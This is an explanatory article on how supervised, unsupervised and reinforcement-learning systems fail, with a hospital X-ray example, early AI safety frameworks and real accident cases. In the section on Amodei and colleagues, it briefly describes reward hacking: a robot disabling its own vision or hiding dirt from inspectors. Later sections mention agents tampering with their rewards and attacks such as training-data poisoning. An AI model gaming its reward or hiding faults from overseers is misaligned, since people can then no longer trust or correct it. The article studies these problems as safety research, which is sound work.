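# Safety and failure modes of supervised and unsupervised learning, compared with reinforcement learning

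## Three ways of learning and what counts as a failure

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Textbooks divide it into three main kinds. Supervised learning fits a model to examples that each come with the desired output, called a label. Unsupervised learning fits a model to data without human-given labels, for instance to sort customers into groups or pick out unusual bank transfers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Engineers now put learned models into medical imaging software, cars and robots, where mistakes can hurt people. The three kinds go wrong in different ways because they learn from different information and are trained towards different measures of success.

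Suppose a hospital builds three versions of a tool to help with chest X-rays. The first is a classifier. It trains on old scans that radiologists have labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and it assigns one of those labels to each new scan. The second is an anomaly detector. It trains on the same scans without the labels and flags new scans that look unlike the ones it trained on. The third is a policy, the RL term for a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Based on what the staff know about a patient so far, it orders an X-ray from the side, a CT, or no further scan. It later receives a score, with points for a correct diagnosis and deductions for radiation and delay.

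| | Classifier (supervised) | Anomaly detector (unsupervised) | Scan-ordering policy (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the data come from? | An archive of labelled scans | The same archive without labels | Patients whose scans the policy orders |
| What signal marks an output as better? | Agreement with the radiologist's label | Fit to the scans themselves | A reward after the decision |
| Do outputs change later inputs? | Not during training | Not during training | Yes |

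### Data, signal and consequences

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, treat where the data comes from as a key difference. A supervised learner receives inputs from a fixed probability distribution, whereas an RL system chooses its own. Their example is a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal bars show how strong the signal is at the current spot, but not where it is strongest or even which way to walk, so the person has to walk around and compare.

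The hospital's policy is in the same position. If it orders a CT, it receives the score for the CT but no information about how a side view would have scored for the same patient. A label provides much more information, because the classifier's training procedure can use the mark "pneumonia" to work out how wrong every possible answer would have been.

The available training signal depends largely on what people can supply. Supervised learning suits tasks that people do easily but cannot put into rules, such as reading handwriting. Barto and Dietterich explain that RL suits tasks that people can score but hardly anyone can demonstrate, such as running a national power grid. Unsupervised learning needs neither demonstrations nor scores from people, since the training procedure computes its signal from the data. A common technique hides part of each item and trains the model to fill it in.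 In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) give the example of a model that has to supply the missing word "spiral" in a sentence about the Milky Way. Engineers call this self-supervised learning. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it as a separate kind, but it shares the defining feature of unsupervised learning, which is that no person has written or checked the answers.

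A wrong mark on one archived scan has no effect on the next scan in the archive, but an order from the policy changes what the doctors know about the patient, how long the queue for the CT machine is, and which data exist for the next round of training. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies this control over actions as a distinguishing feature of RL, and adds that the resulting feedback loops are hard to study in theory and that failures can be catastrophic. In the other two columns, the qualifier in "not during training" matters because once doctors act on the classifier's marks and the hospital retrains on the resulting records, the classifier influences its own later inputs too.

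### What each kind optimises

Every training procedure needs a number to push down or up. In supervised learning it is the loss, a measure of how wrong an output is. Write $x$ for a scan, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $L(y, f(x))$ for the loss, which might simply be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The designer would like to minimise the expected loss over all the cases the tool could meet, which statisticians call the risk:

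$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[L(y, f(x))\big] = \int L(y, f(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability distribution from which scans and labels come. Nobody knows it, so the procedure minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand, the empirical risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The average approximates the risk well if there are enough examples and they are drawn independently from $p(x,y)$. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, examines what this approach omits. The archive may come from a different distribution than the patients do. Even an archive from the right distribution may have no examples of rare cases, such as adults with one lung, and the output for those cases then depends only on assumptions built into the model. A tool with low risk over an endless stream of patients can still do badly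 on the few dozen patients in a small clinic. $L$ compares only labels, but the harm from an error also depends on the patient. Under the 0-or-1 loss, a missed pneumonia in a frail patient counts the same as a false alarm in a healthy one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case, not only on average.

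The proportion of sick patients in the archive causes a less obvious problem. Duarte and colleagues show that a model trained with the usual loss for classifiers learns the probability of disease based on the disease rate in the training set. Suppose the hospital trains on equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy scans, and the model gives a new scan a 90 percent probability of pneumonia, or odds of nine to one. If only 2 percent of the patients who arrive have pneumonia, and the disease looks the same on their scans, the probability is about 16 percent by Bayes' theorem. The correction is easy for a hospital that knows both rates, but many hospitals don't know the rate among their own patients.

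Unsupervised learning has several objectives. A standard one is to maximise the likelihood of the data, that is, to adjust the model's parameters $\phi$ until it assigns high probability to the scans in the archive:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\phi(x_i)$$

The function $f_\phi(x)$ is the probability density that the model gives to scan $x$, and the anomaly detector can flag scans with low density. Tumours, pacemakers, new diseases and new brands of scanner are all unusual, and the formula contains no $y$ to distinguish a tumour from a pacemaker or a new disease from a new brand of scanner. According to Duarte and colleagues, even a perfect estimate of the density does not guarantee good anomaly detection.

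Training only to maximise likelihood also rewards memorising. A flexible enough model with no other restraint gets the best possible training score by putting all its probability on the exact scans in the archive. It then assigns probability zero to any new scan, which is the worst possible score. Supervised networks can often reach zero training loss and still predict new cases well, which is called "benign overfitting", but this is not guaranteed. The National Academies note that statistical bounds on the loss after deployment exist but rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

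In RL the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which depends on the situation at that step, the action the policy chooses and the situation that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deduction for a complication twenty steps later counts for only 12 percent of its original size. Harms that the designer left out of the reward don't count. Because the formula takes an average of sums, gains can offset disasters. For example, a policy that earns 1 point with each of 999 patients and loses 100 points with the thousandth averages about 0.9. It therefore scores higher than a policy that earns 0.8 with every patient, although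 a hospital might well prefer the second policy.

The formula measures a policy by the rewards it would collect and sets no limit on what happens to patients while the system is still learning. Barto and Dietterich observe that a learner has to try both of two options to find the better one, so in the hospital at least one patient must receive the worse option.

They also ask whether the difference between RL and supervised learning is superficial. It is in one direction, because any supervised task becomes an RL task if smaller losses earn larger rewards. The reverse does not work in general. Supervised learning has to be accurate wherever inputs are common, while RL has to find the best action, so a crude model of the rewards is enough if it rates the best action highest. A safety check on RL also has to allow for a reward model that is accurate almost everywhere but greatly overestimates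 the reward for one action. Such a model can pass a test of average error, and the policy will then choose that action.

Many systems combine these kinds of learning, and a current language model uses all three. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes a sequence in which a model first learns only to predict the next piece of text, then imitates example answers, and then trains on human preferences and on rewards that a program computes. Anyone tracing a fault in such a system has to ask which stage of training produced it.

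### From a wrong output to an injury

Safety engineers have separate terms for the steps between a high loss and an injury. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, defines an accident as an unwanted or unplanned event that causes harm, and a hazard as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. A hazard is necessary for an accident but does not always lead to one. The National Academies, adapting a definition from an international standards guide, define harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. The textbook chapter also counts stress, financial loss and damage to society as harm. Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold.

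A failure is the event in which a component or system does not do what it should. For ordinary software a specification settles what that is. Learned models have no meaningful specification, as *Safety* points out, so each version of the hospital's tool needs its own test of failure:

- The classifier fails when its mark differs from the correct diagnosis, and the hospital can count such errors as long as its labels are right.
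- The anomaly detector has no recorded right answer. A radiologist has to look at each flag and judge whether it was useful, and someone also has to sample the scans that it did not flag.
- The policy can fail over a whole sequence. Each order may be defensible while the patient ends up with six scans and a late diagnosis.

If the classifier marks a pneumonia scan as clear, that is a failure. If the hospital routinely sends patients home without an examination when their scans are marked clear, the patient is now in a hazardous situation. If she goes home untreated and becomes seriously ill, that is an accident, and her illness is the harm. A doctor who listens to her chest before discharge can prevent the accident without any change to the model.

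Reliability concerns how rarely a component fails, and safety concerns whether its failures lead to harm. *Safety* illustrates the difference with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that stores flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high can make the tank safe even with thinner, less reliable walls.

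The same can happen in the hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients with pneumonia come through in a year. The classifier misses 50, radiologists who read every scan catch 45 of those, and the other 5 go home untreated. If the hospital then installs a classifier that misses only 20, and drops the second reading because the new model is more accurate, all 20 go home untreated.

Better models alone are unlikely to remove the need for such backstops. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, while safety standards can require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, though the comparison is loose because the two rates are in different units. Even perfect components would not prevent every accident, since accidents also happen when parts that each work as intended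 interact badly, or when people use a system outside the conditions it was built for.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Some errors come from chance and others from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both questions but can settle only the second, by checking a dictionary. Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more or better data could in principle reduce, is called epistemic.

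Epistemic uncertainty in a learned model has two sources. The family of models the designer chose may not contain the best predictor, and the training data may be too limited or too poor to find the best model in that family. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when both problems are solved, because two patients with identical scans can have different diseases.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The hospital's classifier might give 50 percent to a faint shadow when half of a thousand similar shadows in the archive turned out to be pneumonia. It might also give 50 percent to a child's scan when the archive holds only adult scans. Worse, it might give the child's scan 99 percent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that was wrong on two test pictures with stated certainties of 83 and 88 percent.

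The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting. If the classifier sees only a frontal X-ray, its uncertainty about the faint shadow looks irreducible. A side view may make the two diseases easy to tell apart, which would mean the uncertainty came from missing information. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Unlike the classifier, the scan-ordering policy can order the side view.

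The distinction may not change the answer when a system must answer every time. It matters when the system can refer a case to a doctor or request more data, and especially for safety, which Varshney defines as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events.

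## What the first safety frameworks proposed, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups wrote general accounts of how learned models cause harm and what engineers can do about it. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) found that the field's existing notions of safety were either loose or limited to a single use. Some groups borrowed ideas from the engineering of bridges and chemical plants. Others started by asking how robots and game-playing programs could go wrong. Their accounts overlap only in part, and most deal with one or two kinds of learning.

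### Safety borrowed from older engineering

Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. The definition comes from Möller and Hansson, who study safety across branches of engineering. It separates risk, where engineers know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they do not. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would assign probabilities to uncertainty too, but they keep the distinction.

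Minimising the average loss reduces risk but leaves much of the uncertainty that arises when the training data is unrepresentative or lacks rare cases, or when the model is used on only a small number of cases. None of these problems raises the training loss, so a developer who monitors only the training loss gets no warning of them.

How much this matters depends on the application. In Varshney's Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, a wrong output can change someone's life. The model often makes only a few predictions, and its training data may not match the cases it is used on. Type B applications include choosing the top story on a news site or the compression level of a video. These errors do little harm, and the developer can measure performance on millions of clicks. Varshney considers minimising the average loss sufficient for Type B.

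The boundary is open to dispute. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that someone who sees adverts only for lower-paid jobs might end up worse off, but do not count this as a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. A severity threshold applied to each outcome separately also excludes small harms that add up over a hundred million users.

For Type A applications, they adapt four strategies that Möller and Hansson identified across engineering. The first is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by not using hydrogen in an airship. In a learned model, the hazard is often a pattern that holds only in the training data. If people can read the model, they can find and delete such a pattern. Designers can also exclude inputs that do not cause the outcome. Either measure may lower accuracy on data that resemble the training set. In their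 view, explaining an opaque model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

Safety reserves correspond to the extra load that a bridge can bear beyond what its designers expect. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designer does not know, such as the disease rate among future patients or the share of wrong labels. Write $R(f,\theta)$ for the risk of model $f$ under a given $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk that any available model could reach if the designer knew $\theta$. The designer then looks for the model that solves one of two problems:

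$$\min_f \max_\theta \frac{R(f,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_f \max_\theta \big(R(f,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The ratio works like a safety factor and the difference like a safety margin. Both compare a model with the best achievable one in each situation and judge it by its worst showing. They can disagree. Suppose the hospital does not know whether it will keep its old scanner or get a new one, and has to choose between two classifiers with these error rates:

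| | Old scanner | New scanner | Worst ratio to best | Worst difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 points |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 2.5 | 3 points |

Model A, which misreads one scan in five on the new machine, scores better on the ratio, while Model B scores better on the difference. The difference is the better guide here because it reflects how many additional patients get a wrong result. Neither formula protects against a value of $\theta$ that nobody thought to include.

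A related reserve limits how much more harm a model may do to one group of people than to another. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk for a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk for everyone else. The formula they print divides the total expected loss in one group by the total in the other, so it needs a correction for group size. Without it, a model would pass even if a protected group that made up a tenth of the applicants faced ten times the risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered the fairness problem in their own work on loans for solar panels in rural India, where surnames strongly indicate religion and caste. Using applicants' surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair.

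A system fails safely if it causes no harm when it cannot do its job, like an electrical circuit with a fuse. The machine learning version is abstention, in which the model hands a case to a person. When decisions must be made within milliseconds, a person has no time to step in, so the system needs a way to stop by itself.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose interfaces that warn non-specialists when they set up training data or tests badly. They also recommend publishing the data along with the code, since a trained model's behavior depends on both.

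An IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months used two of these strategies. The training set labeled everyone still at the company as staying, so the labels were wrong for those who were about to leave. A few of the predictive inputs concerned employees who had joined when IBM bought their company and whose contracts obliged them to stay for a fixed time, so that pattern would not last. The team discovered this because it had insisted on a model made of readable rules. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data included nobody similar, so the team had a person handle rare cases like this. Because IBM wanted to act on the predictions, for instance by raising salaries, it also mattered whether an input caused resignations or was only correlated with them.

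Varshney and Alemzadeh do not compare outcomes with and without the strategies, which they call far from fully developed. In another of their examples, surgical robots have continued to interrupt operations and cause minor injuries despite built-in safe-fail mechanisms. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in robotic surgery, so Varshney and Alemzadeh searched 14 years of incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to learn which events do serious harm.

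### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. The authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Much of the public debate at the time concerned superintelligent machines, and they wanted to direct attention to problems that researchers could study on existing systems. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design process went wrong, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

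- The designer chose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects). Or it earns reward when it sees no mess, and so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- The designer has the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object (scalable oversight).
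- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. The robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), or it uses methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distribution shift).

This sorting helps in choosing a remedy. More data will not fix a wrong objective, because a robot that learns a bad goal perfectly still does harm. If the robot fails because it trained in the wrong kind of building, a better objective will not help.

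Amodei and colleagues write that some of their problems make sense only in RL, but they don't specify which. Safe exploration must be one, because an ordinary supervised learner takes no actions while it trains. They also discuss side effects entirely in terms of agents, meaning systems that act in an environment. Distribution shift and scalable oversight also arise outside RL but become more complicated within it. Several of their examples of distribution shift involve supervised learning. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, and a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody reviews it.

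Reward hacking is harder to assign to one type of learning. The term belongs to RL, but the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" include an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, and a circuit that engineers evolved by trial and error to keep time, but that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer instead. The hospital's X-ray classifier can suffer from distribution shift and a shortage of expert labels, while its scan-ordering policy can suffer from all five problems.

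The problem of scalable oversight arises whenever people need a long time to judge a system's results. Someone could spend hours inspecting an office after a robot cleans it once, but not after each of thousands of cleanings. Signals such as visible dirt are easy to collect but sometimes wrong. Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised RL, in which the robot sees its true reward for only a small share of its attempts and has to learn which of the easily collected signals predict it. The robot then has no reason to hide dirt under the rug, because the happiness of a user who hasn't found the dirt no longer indicates a high true reward. This assumes that the rare thorough inspections include a look under the rug.

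As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a simulated pole-balancing task in which the agent sees its reward on a random 10 percent of attempts. For supervised learning, the paper proposes distant supervision, where people supply rough rules or facts about the data as a whole instead of a label for each item. A person might specify that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

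Amodei and colleagues considered the existing work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with very advanced AI, more philosophical than their own and not much applied to modern machine learning. In the same year, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an agenda of eight research topics that came closer to current methods. Some of the topics, such as how to measure a system's impact on its surroundings, resemble the five problems. One topic directly concerns supervised learning, namely how to train a classifier to report cases where its training data leave the answer open.

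### Lists for engineers, lawyers and certifiers

The next frameworks were written for people who had to build, approve or regulate products. Faria's *Machine Learning Safety* (2018) surveys the research for safety engineers, covering both supervised learning and RL. Faria's 2017 paper deals with failure modes, the ways a component can fail. *Tutorial* (2019), a guide to safe and reliable machine learning, groups techniques by principles from reliability engineering, such as preventing failures and identifying their causes. It covers only supervised learning and refers readers elsewhere for RL.

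Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed three broader categories in 2018. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop description from the machine learning conference ICLR, adopts them. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling what it does. Reward hacking and side effects fit under specification, and distribution shift under robustness. Assurance has no direct counterpart among the five problems and is closer to Varshney's safe fail and procedural safeguards.

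None of these frameworks gave much space to deliberate attacks. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, catalogues both attacks and accidents. It lists eleven intentional failures, including contaminating the training data and copying a model by sending it queries. It also lists six unintentional ones: reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, natural adversarial examples (unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, which testers find by searching for hard cases), common corruptions such as fog or tilt in a picture, and incomplete testing. It defines reward hacking and side effects only for RL. The six are of different kinds, since fog is a property of an input and incomplete testing is a lapse by developers that could let any of the other five go unnoticed.

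Because of the catalogue, Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers check machine learning systems against a list of threats before release, and its security staff got a standard way to classify weaknesses in such systems. For lawyers, Kumar and colleagues note whether each attack breaks conventional rules of access to a computer. Seven of the eleven do not, because the attacker uses the system much as an ordinary user would. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance from a US national security commission, cites the catalogue along with Faria's 2017 paper.

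Some safety engineers objected to the vocabulary. In an email discussion that followed the catalogue, Ladkin (2019, *Failure Modes in ML*) cautioned that people in "AI safety" do not use "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk, as the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, does. The difference matters to a company that must show its product is safe enough to sell, because a list of failure modes does not establish how much risk is acceptable or whether the product stays below that level.

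Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, addressed the second of those questions. Working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center, they examined how a component's output can bring the wider system into a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed. They set three limits on an output's error. Within the first, the output counts as accurate. Within the second, it still meets the requirement. Beyond the third, it makes the system unsafe. The safety limit can be tighter than the other two, so an output can be accurate and unsafe. The authors also separate behaviour that developers could expect from validation, the tests before release, from behaviour that takes them by surprise. The two distinctions together give four "hazard contribution modes":

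| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly locates lane markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | An RL-trained aircraft avoids a collision by banking left, where the rules of the air require right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

In the lane-marking case, roadworks have changed the lanes, and the developers did not consider temporary or removed markings in the training data. The component finds the old markings and measures the distance to them accurately, but the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. A test of distance accuracy would not reveal the fault. The example also shows a weakness in the scheme, because the failure mode it assigns depends partly on what the developers chose to measure. If they had defined the correct answer as the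 lane the car should follow, the same output would count as an error.

Smith and colleagues recommend that developers prevent the expected modes by accounting for known hazards in the training data, the objective and the tests. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on monitors and fallbacks that work while the system runs. They also provide a template for arranging the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

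### Which kinds of learning the frameworks covered

| Framework | Supervised | Unsupervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney | All formulas | No | No |
| Varshney and Alemzadeh | All formulas | No | In passing |
| Amodei and colleagues | Some problems | Only as a tool | Main focus |
| Taylor and colleagues | Some topics | No topic of its own | Most topics concern agents |
| Faria, 2018 survey | Yes | Not in the stated scope | Yes |
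| Ortega and colleagues | General categories | General categories | General categories |
| *Tutorial* | Yes | No | Refers elsewhere |
| Kumar and colleagues | Most examples | No entry of its own | Two entries, and an example in a third |
| Smith and colleagues | Three examples | Sources of error, no example | One example |

Unsupervised learning received little coverage in these frameworks. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left it out because they judged that RL and supervised learning were enough to illustrate their points, and they expected similar problems in other kinds of learning. Their paper mentions unsupervised methods only as remedies, for example to detect unfamiliar inputs or to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data.

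Smith and colleagues went further and proposed that their four modes apply to all three kinds of learning. They call this a hypothesis. They list sources of error in unsupervised learning but do not work through a hazard from it. They also credit Faria's two papers with adding failure modes for supervised and unsupervised learning. Faria describes the 2018 survey as covering supervised learning and RL, so any unsupervised failure modes are more likely to be in the 2017 paper.

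The gap is more in the formulas and examples than in the basic ideas. Varshney's definition of safety does not require labels. A hospital can ask how much harm its anomaly detector would do by missing a tumour, and how well it knows the chance of a miss. The formulas for safety reserves are harder to transfer because they need a risk $R(f,\theta)$. The only loss available from training the anomaly detector measures how poorly it fits the archived scans, and a detector with a large safety margin on that loss might still miss tumours.

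The hazard contribution modes have a similar difficulty. Where no correct answer is recorded, Smith and colleagues measure error against the best value of the system's own objective. By that standard, an anomaly detector that fits its training data perfectly but fails to flag a tumour is accurate and hazardous. Many different unsupervised faults would fit that description, so it would give an engineer little help in telling them apart.

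### The objection from real accidents

The frameworks also barely covered the people and companies around a model. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) against real events. For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes, reasoning that companies were improving their software with data from cars on public roads.

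In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the test driver, who was there to intervene, was looking at a phone. US crash investigators found that Uber's managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did, and they named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have overridden the system but took no action. The investigators listed overreliance on automation among the main causes, and found that Tesla's monitoring of drivers' handling of the steering wheel did not keep them engaged.

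Varshney and Alemzadeh had also discussed the Tesla crash, which they attributed to an extremely rare combination of the truck's height, its white colour against a bright sky and the positions of the vehicles. They misreport the victim as the truck driver, when it was the driver of the car. By their account, Tesla needed software that recognises rare events and switches to a safe fallback, but the investigators' account implies that it also needed a better way to keep drivers attentive, since the driver was the fallback.

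The example for scalable oversight is Watson, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe report that its advice was often too general to help doctors and that it adapted badly to new findings. When a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Watson did not change its recommendations on the basis of those four cases. Raji and Dobbe attribute the end of the project to this, but that cannot be right, because they date the drug's breakthrough to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the shutdown. The more general problem remains that no doctor trusted the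 tool enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe object to the assumption that side effects occur because well-meaning designers overlook something. Netflix released viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of private records. Companies may also know about a harm, such as addiction to screens, and accept it because it falls on other people. Raji and Dobbe argue from these cases that safety research should study mistakes in everyday engineering as well as flaws in theory, derive its problems from real cases, and consider everyone a system affects instead of only what its designers intended.

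A defender of the technical lists can reply that Amodei and colleagues set out research problems in machine learning, not a full account of why accidents happen. They state that their methods cannot replace extensive testing, and they refer to privacy and fairness as separate subjects. Also, neither crash would have happened without the technical fault. If Uber's software had recognised the woman in time, the driver's phone would not have mattered. Raji and Dobbe answer that the cars were in effect still under test and everyone expected the software to fail at times, so safety depended on the other precautions.

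The defender can also question whether the cases match the problems. Amodei and colleagues use "exploration" to mean that a system tries new actions to learn from the results. Uber's car was instead collecting data for later training, and its failure to identify a pedestrian in an unusual place looks more like distribution shift, a problem that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Watson fits its heading better. Its developers could not access patients' experience and used published papers instead, as one would expect when an objective is hard to evaluate directly. A few hand-picked cases covering three problems also cannot show how often accidents in general have organisational causes.

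The criticism applies less to the 2016 frameworks that came from engineering. Varshney included training and audits among the procedural safeguards, and regular audits of test drivers might have caught the problem at Uber. But his account of these safeguards dealt mainly with software interfaces and open data, and said little about how a company makes sure its staff follow the rules. The crashes most weaken the case for safeguards that hand control to a person, such as abstention and manual override, because nobody in either car was ready to take over.

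### Safety research since

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. The number of papers per year had grown since 2016. Building on DeepMind's categories, the review distinguishes eight types of risk. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that have to learn from partly wrong labels. It is followed by lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data distributions. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards. Research on testing physical systems such as robots in the real world was still fairly limited, which supports part of Raji and Dobbe's complaint.

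Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. The map has one cluster each for safe RL, supervised learning, adversarial attacks and the motives behind the research. It has none for unsupervised learning, although they searched for that phrase. This is weak evidence that safety research neglected unsupervised learning, because the study excluded papers tied to one narrow application, and much work on anomaly detection concerns a single use such as card fraud or machine faults. The map also leaves out terms that appear in fewer than ten papers.

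The review closed too early to include most work on current language models. Newer lists tend to cover whole applications instead of single models. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failures of language-model applications by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its prompt and other context, or in the surrounding software, such as the tools it calls. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail, why, and how they would notice. The causes it lists include bad data, faulty models, excessive trust in automation, and unclear rules about whom to alert. An engineer who used this procedure on the Tesla or Uber car would have to consider the driver and the company as well as the software.

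## Training for the wrong target: labels, losses and rewards

A supervised model can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still cause harm if people chose the labels or the loss badly. Amodei and colleagues discussed wrong objectives mainly for agents, but supervised learning can have them too. A label may be a proxy, recording something easier to measure than what people care about. Some labels are mistakes. A loss may also give a fatal error and a trivial one the same penalty. A reward in RL can have all of these flaws, and an RL system also searches for behaviour that exploits them.

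### A label that measures something else

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict which patients need them most. Databases don't record need directly, so the maker of one widely used product trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs next year from this year's insurance claims. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

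Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the software's scores and inputs for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital, together with their later costs and medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers tested whether patients with the same score had the same outcome regardless of race:

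$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

Here $R$ is the risk score and $Y$ is an outcome. The software nearly passed with cost as $Y$, since Black patients in the top 5 percent of scores cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it failed when $Y$ was health, because at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

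The two results differ because hospitals spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including poor transport, work and childcare duties, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. The software did not use race as an input, but it reproduced the gap in spending because it predicted costs accurately.

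To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But this simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software knows in advance. A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

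| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

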